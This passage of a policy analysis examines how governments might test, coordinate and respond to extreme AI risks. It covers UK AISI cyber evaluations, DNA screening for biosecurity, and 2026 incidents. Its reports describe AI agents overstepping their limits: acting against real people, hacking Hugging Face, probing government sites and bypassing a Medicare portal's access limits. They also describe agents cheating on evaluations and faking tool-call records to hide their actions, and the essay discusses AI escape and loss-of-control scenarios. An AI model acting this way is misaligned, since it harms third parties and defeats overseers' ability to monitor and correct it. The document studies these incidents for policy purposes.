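Some of those numbers have to come from tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart of the federal AI testing center, has published details of its work that show what such tests require. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16.

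AISI then received a later version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, some of that improvement could be luck. But the later version also completed an attack on a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. Both networks were small and had nobody defending them, so the results are only weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-protected company.

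AISI spent the next months on harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that those two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian report, gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of technical problems.

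The test conditions favored the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI's own review had missed the mistake. An event tree based on the network's plans would not have included it.

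Work like this depends on early access to models. Diario TI reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, shortly before OpenAI released it. The median run took more than 15 hours, so a four-day test leaves little time to borrow staff from other departments. AISI also needed a version without the usual cyber safeguards, which only the developer can supply if the model stays on the developer's computers.

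For this test, computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so twelve runs would cost about $2,000. But a tester who spends too little on computing power will underestimate the model. On the 32-step attack, AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

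Staff are the main expense. In June 2023 the British department that later housed AISI had one AI researcher. By the following May AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and building its first sets of tests took thousands of hours. A government can evidently assemble such a team within a year if it wants to, though the US center has had much less money to do so.

These people also have to keep the tests from doing harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well beyond their assigned task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most testing around October 1, after tightening control over internet access and adding live monitoring. Biologists who work with dangerous pathogens could probably help, since their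 laboratories have long had rules for containment and for stopping work after an accident, but they wouldn't know how an AI agent might escape.

A tester also can't rely on the score alone. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to check an agent's steps as well as its answer. An analyst trained on asteroid data would know to question the score but would need to learn almost everything else about testing agents.

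Pooling experts across risks looks most useful for work that requires security clearances. AISI has argued that government evaluators can draw on national security expertise and information that others lack. In the United States, some of this information is classified, and the Defense and Energy departments already employ weapons specialists cleared to see it. An AI body could borrow these specialists, as the 2024 Senate framework suggested, instead of hiring and clearing its own.

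The third premise therefore holds for weapons specialists, whom several offices need, but not for the engineers who test AI models. Pooling saves money when two offices would otherwise hire the same kind of person. An office that tracks asteroids has no model testers to share, so housing it with an AI team would save little except rent on office space.

AISI has also brought specialists together without becoming an all-hazards office, much as the federal AI testing center planned to do through its TRAINS taskforce. In October, AISI's chemistry and biology team tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, helped review the design of Zero Energy.

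### Who would misjudge AI

One objection to relying on generalists is that they would misjudge AI risk. Someone used to assessing flood risk might expect last year's estimate to hold this year. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two models released soon afterwards exceeded both trends. The NCSC now advises organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

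A generalist who reads that two models solved Zero Energy every time could also overestimate the risk and conclude that AI can break into any company. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against that conclusion. To avoid it, a reader has to know what the test left out and how much each omission matters.

AI specialists also get forecasts wrong. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare adds that AISI had been raising its forecasts of cyber progress all year and that the models still outpaced them.

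That is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including those of the best-informed testers, but not to hand the forecasting to generalists, since nothing suggests they would have done better. AISI also discovered its error within weeks of the models' release because it had built a test that could prove it wrong.

The better reply to the objection is that AI specialists don't know enough about everything else. AISI measured what the models did to one simulated network. Haigh said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, based on the security practices his agency commonly sees, which AISI's test didn't measure. He also predicted that freely downloadable models would have similar abilities during 2027, using AISI's finding that they trail the best models by four to six months. That date is more useful to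 an emergency planner than a score on a simulated network.

For other dangers, the missing knowledge is further from computing. An AI engineer can record that a model gave detailed instructions for growing a virus, but a microbiologist has to judge whether the instructions would work. Grid engineers know how long a power company could operate by hand after an attack, and hospital managers know when their generators would run out of fuel.

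But Haigh specializes in computer security, and the microbiologist and the grid engineer are specialists too. The reply shows that AI testers need experts on other hazards, but not that they need a generalist in charge. The shared-expertise argument is persuasive partly because it conflates these two needs.

### Where older expertise applies

Expertise from other risks is more useful for problems further from the model. In the second event tree, a grid engineer can estimate how long the blackout would last almost as well as for one caused by an ice storm. The company's security staff can help with the step before that. Assessing the first two steps, the model's abilities and its safeguards, requires people who work with frontier models every week.

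Generalists in risk analysis can help with every step, even if they aren't the best judges of any. They can run the forecasting rounds and make experts write down their assumptions. A few such people could work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI, which is a good reason to share staff for these tasks. They would need at least one colleague who could read a model evaluation critically. Otherwise, they would have to accept the testers' conclusions about the first half of the tree without checking them.

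None of this requires moving the testers into a general office. The Federation of American Scientists report lists better government capacity to evaluate models as one option and a coordination hub, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, as another. It offers both for discussion, not as recommendations. Like the Super Intelligence Force, the hub would draw on many agencies but deal only with AI.

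## AI-enabled bioweapons and other risks that cross agencies

The experts whom AI testers need mostly work for agencies that deal with other hazards, and so do many of the people who would have to contain the damage if someone misused a model. This gives an all-hazards coordinator what may be its most intuitive defense. Different writers supply different parts of it, and together they make the following argument:

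1. Much of extreme AI risk runs through another hazard, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war.
2. The defenses against those hazards belong to different agencies.
3. Someone above the agencies must set priorities among the defenses.
4. That person should be responsible for all catastrophic hazards.

If the first three steps hold, they show that the government needs coordination, but not how much one coordinator should cover. Biological attack is a good test case because its defenses are easy to tell apart and researchers have measured part of the danger in a laboratory.

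### Three layers of defense

Suppose someone with little training asks an AI model for help making a dangerous pathogen. The developer's safeguards may block the request. If they don't, the person still needs genetic material, and a company that makes DNA to order can refuse to sell it. If that fails too, doctors and health officials may notice the outbreak early enough to limit the deaths.

AI developers run the first layer, and the federal AI testing center can examine it only by invitation. Safeguards also work poorly once a model is free to download, because users can remove them. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that this makes China's more open AI industry harder to govern through model safeguards.

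Screening of DNA orders changed a great deal in 2026. A supplier that screens compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. Gammack argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if screening is left to each company, one that skips the checks may win the orders that careful companies turn down. He works for a DNA supplier and would gain from rules that bind his competitors, but he is probably right about the incentive.

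On November 5, 2026, the White House made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal life-science funding. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, describes the rules. Scientists with this funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and use a screener that NIST has checked, which must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

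The new US policy on synthetic DNA doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Terrorists are unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy will stop them mainly if suppliers find it easier to screen everyone than to run separate systems for federally funded customers and others. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes they will, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report based on coverage in the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford worries about NIST, which has a lot to do in a short time and no assurance of enough money. NIST does have some experience from a program that predates the policy, described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*.

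Congress could cover the remaining buyers. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the momentum for screening partly to bipartisan agreement and industry support, but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles.

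Another 2026 policy applies earlier in the process, to the research itself. In July the government barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes work that could make a biological agent more harmful and cause serious damage to society. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, violators risk losing their funding, so this policy also mainly constrains people who take federal money.

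Disease surveillance and medical response belong mainly to the Department of Health and Human Services. Its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks with state and local health departments. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also cites, considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help in either a natural or a deliberate pandemic.

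| Layer | Who does most of the work | Federal role in early December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on models | AI developers | The federal AI testing center, part of NIST, tests by invitation | No federal power to require safeguards |
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers and screeners | NIST sets standards and checks screeners; the FBI is among the authorities that receive reports | Buyers without federal funding |
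| Surveillance and medical response | Hospitals and health departments | Health and Human Services, including the CDC | Vaccines and hospital readiness, on Gronvall's view |

The defenses are therefore spread across several agencies, though NIST has a part in the first two layers. Its head is also the acting director of the testing center. If testers found that a new model made DNA screening less reliable, that official could tell the screening staff the same day. But the head of NIST can't give orders to the FBI or move money into vaccines.

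### How a change in one layer affects the others

The agencies' work is connected, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that safeguards on models let through 50% of attempts at a biological attack, DNA screening lets through 40% of those, and surveillance and medical response fail to contain 70% of those that pass screening. Then 14% of attempts (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7) get past all three.

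Now suppose a new way of getting around the safeguards spreads online, and 90% of attempts pass the first layer. The total rises to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 25%. To bring it back to 14% without repairing the safeguards, screening could let through only about 22% of attempts instead of 40%, since 0.14 ÷ (0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22. DNA suppliers would have to stop 78 of every 100 attempts that reached them instead of 60, although nothing had changed in their own industry.

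That might be hard to achieve. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a November post, lists goals that the funder Sentinel Bio has proposed for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders, and 90% of suppliers should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and nine-tenths of those recognized a dangerous order, 72% of all suppliers would catch it. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would then have a 28% chance of avoiding detection, slightly more than the 22% the example allows.

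The multiplication also assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that attempts which pass one layer are no more or less likely to pass the next. In practice, a skilled attacker is likely to do better against all of them. Suppose half the attempts come from skilled people, who get past the three layers 80%, 70% and 90% of the time, and half from novices, who get past them 20%, 10% and 50% of the time. The averages are still 50%, 40% and 70%. But about 50% of the skilled attempts and 1% of the novices' pass all three layers, so the overall share is about 26%. An official who knew only the averages would put it at 14%, little more than half the true figure.

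AI could make this worse by giving novices some of the abilities of skilled people and by weakening several layers directly. Gammack warns that current screening becomes less reliable when AI helps design sequences that don't resemble known threats. If the shares that pass each layer rose to 90%, 60% and 80%, the share that passes all three would reach 43%, about three times the original figure. The health department would have seen a rise of only ten percentage points in its own layer.

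AI could also help defenders recognize dangerous sequences that a simple comparison misses, or detect an unusual pattern of illness sooner. NTI wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences, which would use knowledge of what AI can design to improve screening. AI's overall effect on the defenses depends partly on whether that kind of information reaches the right agency in time.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

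The danger also depends on whether a model makes novices much more capable, which a test of written answers can't establish. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the methods.

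The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial tested what people could do with part of the first layer missing.

Only four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group finished that task about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

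Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, to 2.62, which would mean AI more than doubled it. A modest benefit is the most plausible reading, but the trial doesn't rule out no benefit.

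The participants' records suggest why AI didn't help more. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Lack of skill is therefore a separate barrier that the three-layer calculation omits. No agency maintains it, and better AI could lower it without anyone in government noticing.

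The main weakness of the trial is its size. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, an effect large enough to worry a biosecurity official.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, which made their work easier. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside the sessions, and an attacker might have more time, more training or better tools. The researchers caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

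The result also concerns models from mid-2025. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require DNA screening. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes the letter's warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". The letter gives the signatories' judgment about where AI is heading, but it does not measure what novices can do with the newer models.

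The Decoder adds that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. This is limited evidence of uplift, because the models in the trial already did well on similar questions and their users still gained little. A better reason to expect more uplift from later models is that wrong sequences held participants back, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer such errors. The 2025 result is a useful starting point, but it may understate what models could do by late 2026.

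The open letter also illustrates a problem with leaving priorities to the organizations involved. As ChinaTalk points out, the AI executives asked for a rule whose costs fall mainly on DNA suppliers. Many suppliers also want the rule, and it may be the best available measure. Still, an AI company isn't the right judge of whether the next dollar should go to model safeguards, DNA screening or vaccines.

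### A model of risk that crosses agencies

*Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' main report on AI and global security, offers the fullest support for a coordinator above the agencies. It came out in May after a series of workshops with more than 300 participants. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, helped fund it.

The report uses a formula common in national security: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers the people or systems that could cause harm, along with their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows. Officials can lower the risk by reducing any of the three. Polio vaccination, for example, made people less vulnerable and left the virus fewer opportunities to spread.

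AI can raise all three at once. In the biological case, a model could give an attacker new abilities, make DNA screening less reliable and leave health officials less time to respond. To use invented figures again, suppose each term rose by half. An agency that watched only one term would see a 50% increase, but one that combined all three would see that their product was about 3.4 times as large as before.

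FAS warns against treating the formula as a literal equation, for much the same reason that the three-layer calculation can mislead. Attackers adapt to new defenses, and the harm from one attack can encourage the next. Because the terms affect one another, an agency can't assume that halving vulnerability will halve risk. This makes coordination harder but also more useful, since the agency that strengthens one defense may not be the one that sees attackers target another.

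FAS recommends layered defenses, so that if one fails others remain, and it considers government capacity the foundation for all of them. It wants a larger federal AI testing center and more technical staff across agencies. It also proposes a reserve of AI experts who already have security clearances and could join the government quickly in a crisis. Finally, it recommends better channels for agencies to learn about incidents from developers and share warnings with other governments.

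The report doesn't choose an office to coordinate this work. It lists several possible homes for the capacity: the Commerce Department, a process run by the National Security Council (the White House body that coordinates security policy), Homeland Security, Defense, Energy, the intelligence agencies or some combination. None of these is an official responsible for all catastrophic risks. FAS therefore supports the first three steps of the argument but takes no position on the fourth.

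It also mentions that Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, worked together without a superior on safeguards to keep Anthropic's models from helping people with nuclear weapons. The company had the model and the agency had the knowledge, so both could contribute without giving up anything important. An official above them is needed when agencies want the same money or staff, or when one party has to bear costs for another's benefit, as the DNA suppliers would in the example.

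### How much one coordinator should cover

If someone has to set priorities for biological defense, at least three kinds of official could do it, and only one of them would be responsible for all hazards.

The Super Intelligence Force is the nearest existing candidate. Its charter covers biosecurity and its members include health officials, so it could pass warnings from AI testers to the people in charge of screening and medical response. But many defenses also protect against dangers unrelated to AI. A hypothetical vaccine program might prevent an average of 100 deaths a year, 10 of them from AI-assisted attacks, while the same money spent on model safeguards would prevent 20 deaths, all from such attacks. An official responsible only for AI would have reason to prefer the safeguards, even though the vaccines would save five times as many people.

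A biosecurity coordinator would count all 100 deaths. S. 3741 moves slightly toward creating such a role, because it would order an assessment of federal biosecurity powers and a plan to close the gaps. The coordinator would cover natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks, whether or not AI was involved, but would have no reason to follow asteroids or volcanoes. This narrower role is enough for choosing between vaccines and safeguards.

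The argument for covering all hazards also requires that the hazards share enough defenses, or compete for enough of the same money, for separate coordinators to work poorly. Hospitals, for example, need spare beds in a pandemic, backup power in a blackout and burn units after a nuclear explosion. A biosecurity official and a cybersecurity official might each undervalue a stronger hospital system, because each would count only part of the benefit.

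Many other defenses protect against only one kind of threat. Screening DNA orders does not protect the power grid, and a safeguard that blocks biological questions may not stop someone from writing malicious software. Most of the shared defenses apply after an attack has succeeded. The interaction argument therefore supports a general coordinator for preparedness more strongly than it supports one who also directs the prevention of AI misuse.

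### Cyberattacks and nuclear crises

The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks, which FAS calls perhaps the most immediate path to a worst-case outcome. AI can help attackers adjust to defenders' responses during an attack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advises operators of critical infrastructure, but the Energy Department works with power companies and the Treasury with banks. An attack on one sector can quickly disrupt others. A power failure, for example, may also cut communications and delay military operations.

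Hazards can also combine. If criminals shut down hospital computers during a severe outbreak, the medical response would weaken when it was most needed, and neither a cybersecurity official nor a biosecurity official would be responsible for the whole problem. The Super Intelligence Force could step in if AI had played a part, but it would have no obvious role if the outbreak was natural and the criminals used ordinary software. An all-hazards coordinator would have a role in either case, which is some of the best support for the fourth step.

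Nuclear risk provides less support for putting AI under an all-hazards coordinator. FAS considers AI unlikely to help terrorists build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term, and is more concerned about simpler radiological attacks and mistakes during a crisis. Besides the false warnings that RAND described, a strike on a radar that serves both conventional and nuclear forces might look like an attempt to disable the nuclear forces.

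The remedies include human control over the decision to launch and reliable communication between rival governments. These are matters for the military, diplomats and the President. The agencies involved need someone above them to coordinate their work, and the President already has the National Security Council to do this. A new coordinator could point out that an AI system had made a warning less trustworthy, but would probably have no authority over nuclear forces.

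### When AI itself is the hazard

This argument assumes that AI does its damage through a danger that another agency already manages. The most serious objection is that loss of control need not work that way. If an AI system copies itself to other computers and resists attempts to shut it down, the system itself is the first problem, whatever it does next, and no health department or power regulator has a defense against it.

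FAS describes two ways people could lose control to AI. In one, AI systems take over more of AI research, and progress speeds up until people can no longer control the results. In the other, governments and companies gradually hand over decisions to systems they understand less and less. The gradual version might never cause a pandemic or a blackout. Each agency could find that its own AI tools worked well, even as people lost influence over the most important decisions.

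A defender of the interaction argument could reply that an uncontrolled system would still need a way to cause harm. FAS suggests it might carry out cyberattacks, manipulate information, acquire money or speed up dangerous research. Secure networks and careful screening of DNA orders would then help, even if the attacker wasn't human. RAND's chapter on AI also found that most of its pathways to catastrophe involved other dangers. The reply is reasonable for a fast, visible attack, but it barely addresses the gradual loss of influence.

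Even for the fast kind, the existing defenses might not hold for long. In the invented example, 14% of attempts passed all three biological layers. A human group might make one attempt before the police found it, but an AI system running on many computers could keep trying. If it made ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.86^10, or about 78%. Keeping such a system from escaping is more important than improving each defense it might later meet. Containment requires secure testing environments, close monitoring and a way to shut the system down, all of which require access to the model and people who understand it.

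The strength of this objection depends on what one expects from AI. FAS distinguishes people who see AI as a powerful but normal technology from those who expect increasingly autonomous systems that may escape control. On the first view, people remain the source of the threat, and most extreme AI risk involves hazards that other agencies know. All four risks in the 2024 Senate framework fit that description. On the second view, the AI system may itself be the adversary, and a coordinator whose main strength is knowledge of other hazards would be least prepared for the most important danger.

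## Who acts when an AI system causes an emergency

If containment fails and an AI system does serious damage, someone has to help the people it harms and someone has to stop the system. The federal government has decades of practice at relief work but almost none at stopping an AI system that belongs to a private company.

### How federal disaster response works

Suppose an ice storm cuts power to half a state for two weeks. Local officials open shelters, and the state sends supplies and staff. If that isn't enough, the governor asks the President to declare an emergency or a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. The declaration releases federal money and lets FEMA assign work to other agencies.

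The lead agency depends on the event. FEMA coordinates most disasters, Health and Human Services leads in a public health emergency, and the FBI leads the investigation after a terrorist attack. The government's general plan, the National Response Framework, divides the work into emergency support functions, each with a coordinating agency. For example, the Energy Department handles power supplies, and Health and Human Services handles medical care. Agencies rehearse these roles in exercises. They also keep continuity plans, which list the work that must not stop, the officials who would take over from absent leaders, and the places where staff could work if they lost their offices.

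If an AI system caused the same blackout by attacking the power company, most of this would work unchanged, but a major disaster declaration might be harder to justify. The Stafford Act defines a major disaster as a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause", a fire, flood or explosion. A blackout caused by software may be none of these. The President could still declare an emergency, which is a broader category but brings more limited aid. Congress could amend the definition of a major disaster to cover such blackouts, which would also help after an ordinary cyberattack.

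Continuity plans would need to account for the loss of a widely used AI model. If the government had to shut one down, agencies that relied on it would need another way to work. A second office, which protects an agency from a flood, wouldn't help if both offices used the same model.

### Managing the damage and stopping the source

The argument for an all-hazards response is that a hospital without power needs fuel for its generators whatever caused the blackout. Nobody may know the cause in the first hours, when people most need a plan, so a plan that depended on knowing it would be useless then. Planning for effects also partly answers RAND's objection that AI's pathways to catastrophe were too many and too vague to plan for.

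*Building global resilience to AI risks*, a post from the philanthropic organization Founders Pledge, similarly favors general disaster preparedness, partly because the same measures help against several threats and build on existing crisis management. Full prevention, by contrast, requires deep technical knowledge of AI. But the measures the post lists as promising also include ways to shut down a dangerous system and plans for containing one, which FEMA's ordinary work doesn't cover.

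The objection to relying on the all-hazards approach is that, unlike an ice storm, an AI system that causes a power outage may still be running when the repair crews arrive. If it can get back into the power company's network, it can undo their work. Stopping it takes people who understand the model and an official with the legal power to make its developer act.

Other hazards, like AI, can keep doing damage during the response. In 2010 oil flowed from BP's damaged Deepwater Horizon well into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The Coast Guard directed the federal response, but BP had the equipment to close the well, and government scientists helped judge whether its methods would work. Federal law requires anyone in charge of such a facility to report a spill as soon as they know of it, and it lets the government direct the cleanup.

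An AI emergency would also need prompt notice from a private company, an independent technical diagnosis and authority over its source. The objection therefore doesn't weaken the case for all-hazards relief, but it shows that relief is only part of the response.

### Who told whom in 2026

None of the incidents in 2026 caused a blackout or closed a hospital, so they are weak evidence of how well FEMA would cope with such an emergency. They are a better test of whether the government would learn about a dangerous system in time.

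The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, lasted from July 11 to July 13. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story based largely on unnamed sources, reconstructs the response. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. OpenAI employees found clues in their own logs over the weekend of July 18–19, and the two companies first discussed the attack on or around July 20. By then Hugging Face had called the FBI. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21. OpenAI told Reuters that the account contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.

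The FBI was the first federal body known to have heard about the attack, and it heard from the victim. Contacting the FBI was sensible, since a 2016 presidential directive on cyber incidents gave it the lead in pursuing attackers and Homeland Security the lead in helping victims. The FBI can investigate a break-in and, with a court's approval, seize evidence, but it has no general power to suspend an AI model for being unsafe. Reuters couldn't establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation.

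OpenAI said it had informed law enforcement and other government authorities, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI AI Hacked Hugging Face In Hours, Attack Could've Taken Humans Weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report. It is not clear which authorities it informed or when. Revell (2026) reports in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident by July 23. TASS's *Reuters*, a Russian summary of Reuters coverage, identifies the official following it as Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. His office advises the President and coordinates policy, but it doesn't regulate developers.

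A second group of incidents involved government websites. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had collected public information from two SEC websites and the Census Bureau. The company found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials or reached nonpublic information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).

The same day, the research lab Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) adds that the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at five states, though it couldn't clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

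By then, OpenAI was notifying dozens of organizations as its review continued. According to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, it notified those whose security controls its models might have bypassed, whose services they might have disrupted, or whose sites they had otherwise affected. OpenAI generally kept their names private. It isn't clear when each federal agency heard, or whether any office received the full list. An agency that hears only about its own website can secure it, but can't tell whether the same AI agents are probing other sites.

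The longest known delay in notification was in Australia. On June 18, an OpenAI agent got past access limits on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the incident. The Insider's Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records.

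| Incident | When the agents acted | When OpenAI learned of it | Who in government heard, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Around July 18–20 | The FBI, from Hugging Face, by about July 20; the White House by July 23 |
| US government websites | Not clear | During its review of past activity, partly from Transluce | The affected agencies, on dates that aren't clear; OpenAI went public on September 25 |
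| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August | The Australian government, September 10 |

In the Medicare case, at least six weeks passed before OpenAI knew what had happened, and at least ten more days before it told the government. A reporting deadline that starts when the company finds out could have shortened only the second delay. To shorten the first, the company would have to monitor its agents more closely.

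In a letter dated September 15, ten House members from both parties similarly argued that the public can't rely on what companies choose to report, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They noted that OpenAI had been unaware of the Hugging Face attack for about a week.

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. The usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. An all-hazards office can evidently receive such reports, but it still needs someone who can tell which ones are urgent. The Super Intelligence Force is reviewing how the federal government should learn of incidents.

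### Working out what happened

Once officials know which developer is involved, they have to find out whether the system is still running, what it can reach and whether other copies might do the same thing. In July even the victim had trouble getting technical help. NDTV Profit reports that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese AI model to analyze the attack because proprietary models' safeguards, which are meant to stop attackers, had blocked its requests. An agreement made before an emergency could give verified victims access to the models they need.

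OpenAI at first saw the attack mainly as a security problem. By late September, MeriTalk reports, it had concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The company can repair a weak testing environment, but if the problem is the model's behavior, other copies may behave the same way elsewhere, and officials have reason to ask about all of them.

Investigators who rely on the logs alone could also misjudge what the agents did. Redwood Research and METR's independent review of the incident, published on August 26, found that agents had explored ways to manipulate or hide records of their actions. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated contained successfully faked tool calls, the records of an agent using other software. The reviewers considered this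 small-scale. The federal AI testing center is the natural place in government for this kind of analysis, but it works with American developers by invitation.

### The power to stop a model

Criminal law is a weak tool in an emergency caused by an AI system. Prosecutors usually act after the damage, and federal computer-crime law mostly covers people who break in knowingly or intentionally. Knowledge or intent is hard to prove if nobody told the AI agents to attack. For emergencies, this weakens President Trump's September 14 argument that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies.

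Emergency powers don't fit much better. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security published a study of how well the government could handle AI risks, and Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *PREPARED, NOT PARALYZED*, went through the main ones:

- The National Emergencies Act lets the President activate more than 130 other legal powers but creates none itself.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only if the emergency comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, which makes it a poor fit for an American company's model.
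- The Defense Production Act gives the President broad power over industry, but its key provisions had expired by November 1, 2025.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian agencies to secure their systems within hours or days. In 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a vulnerable product. It can't give a private AI developer such an order.

Trump's claim has better support from June 2026, when the administration used export controls to make Anthropic remove public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). So the government can take a model off the market quickly. But members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, a legal technology firm sued, and the Commerce Department withdrew the controls by the end of the month. A developer that doubted such an order could lose valuable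 time contesting it. Restricting public access also wouldn't stop an agent attacking from inside its developer's own tests.

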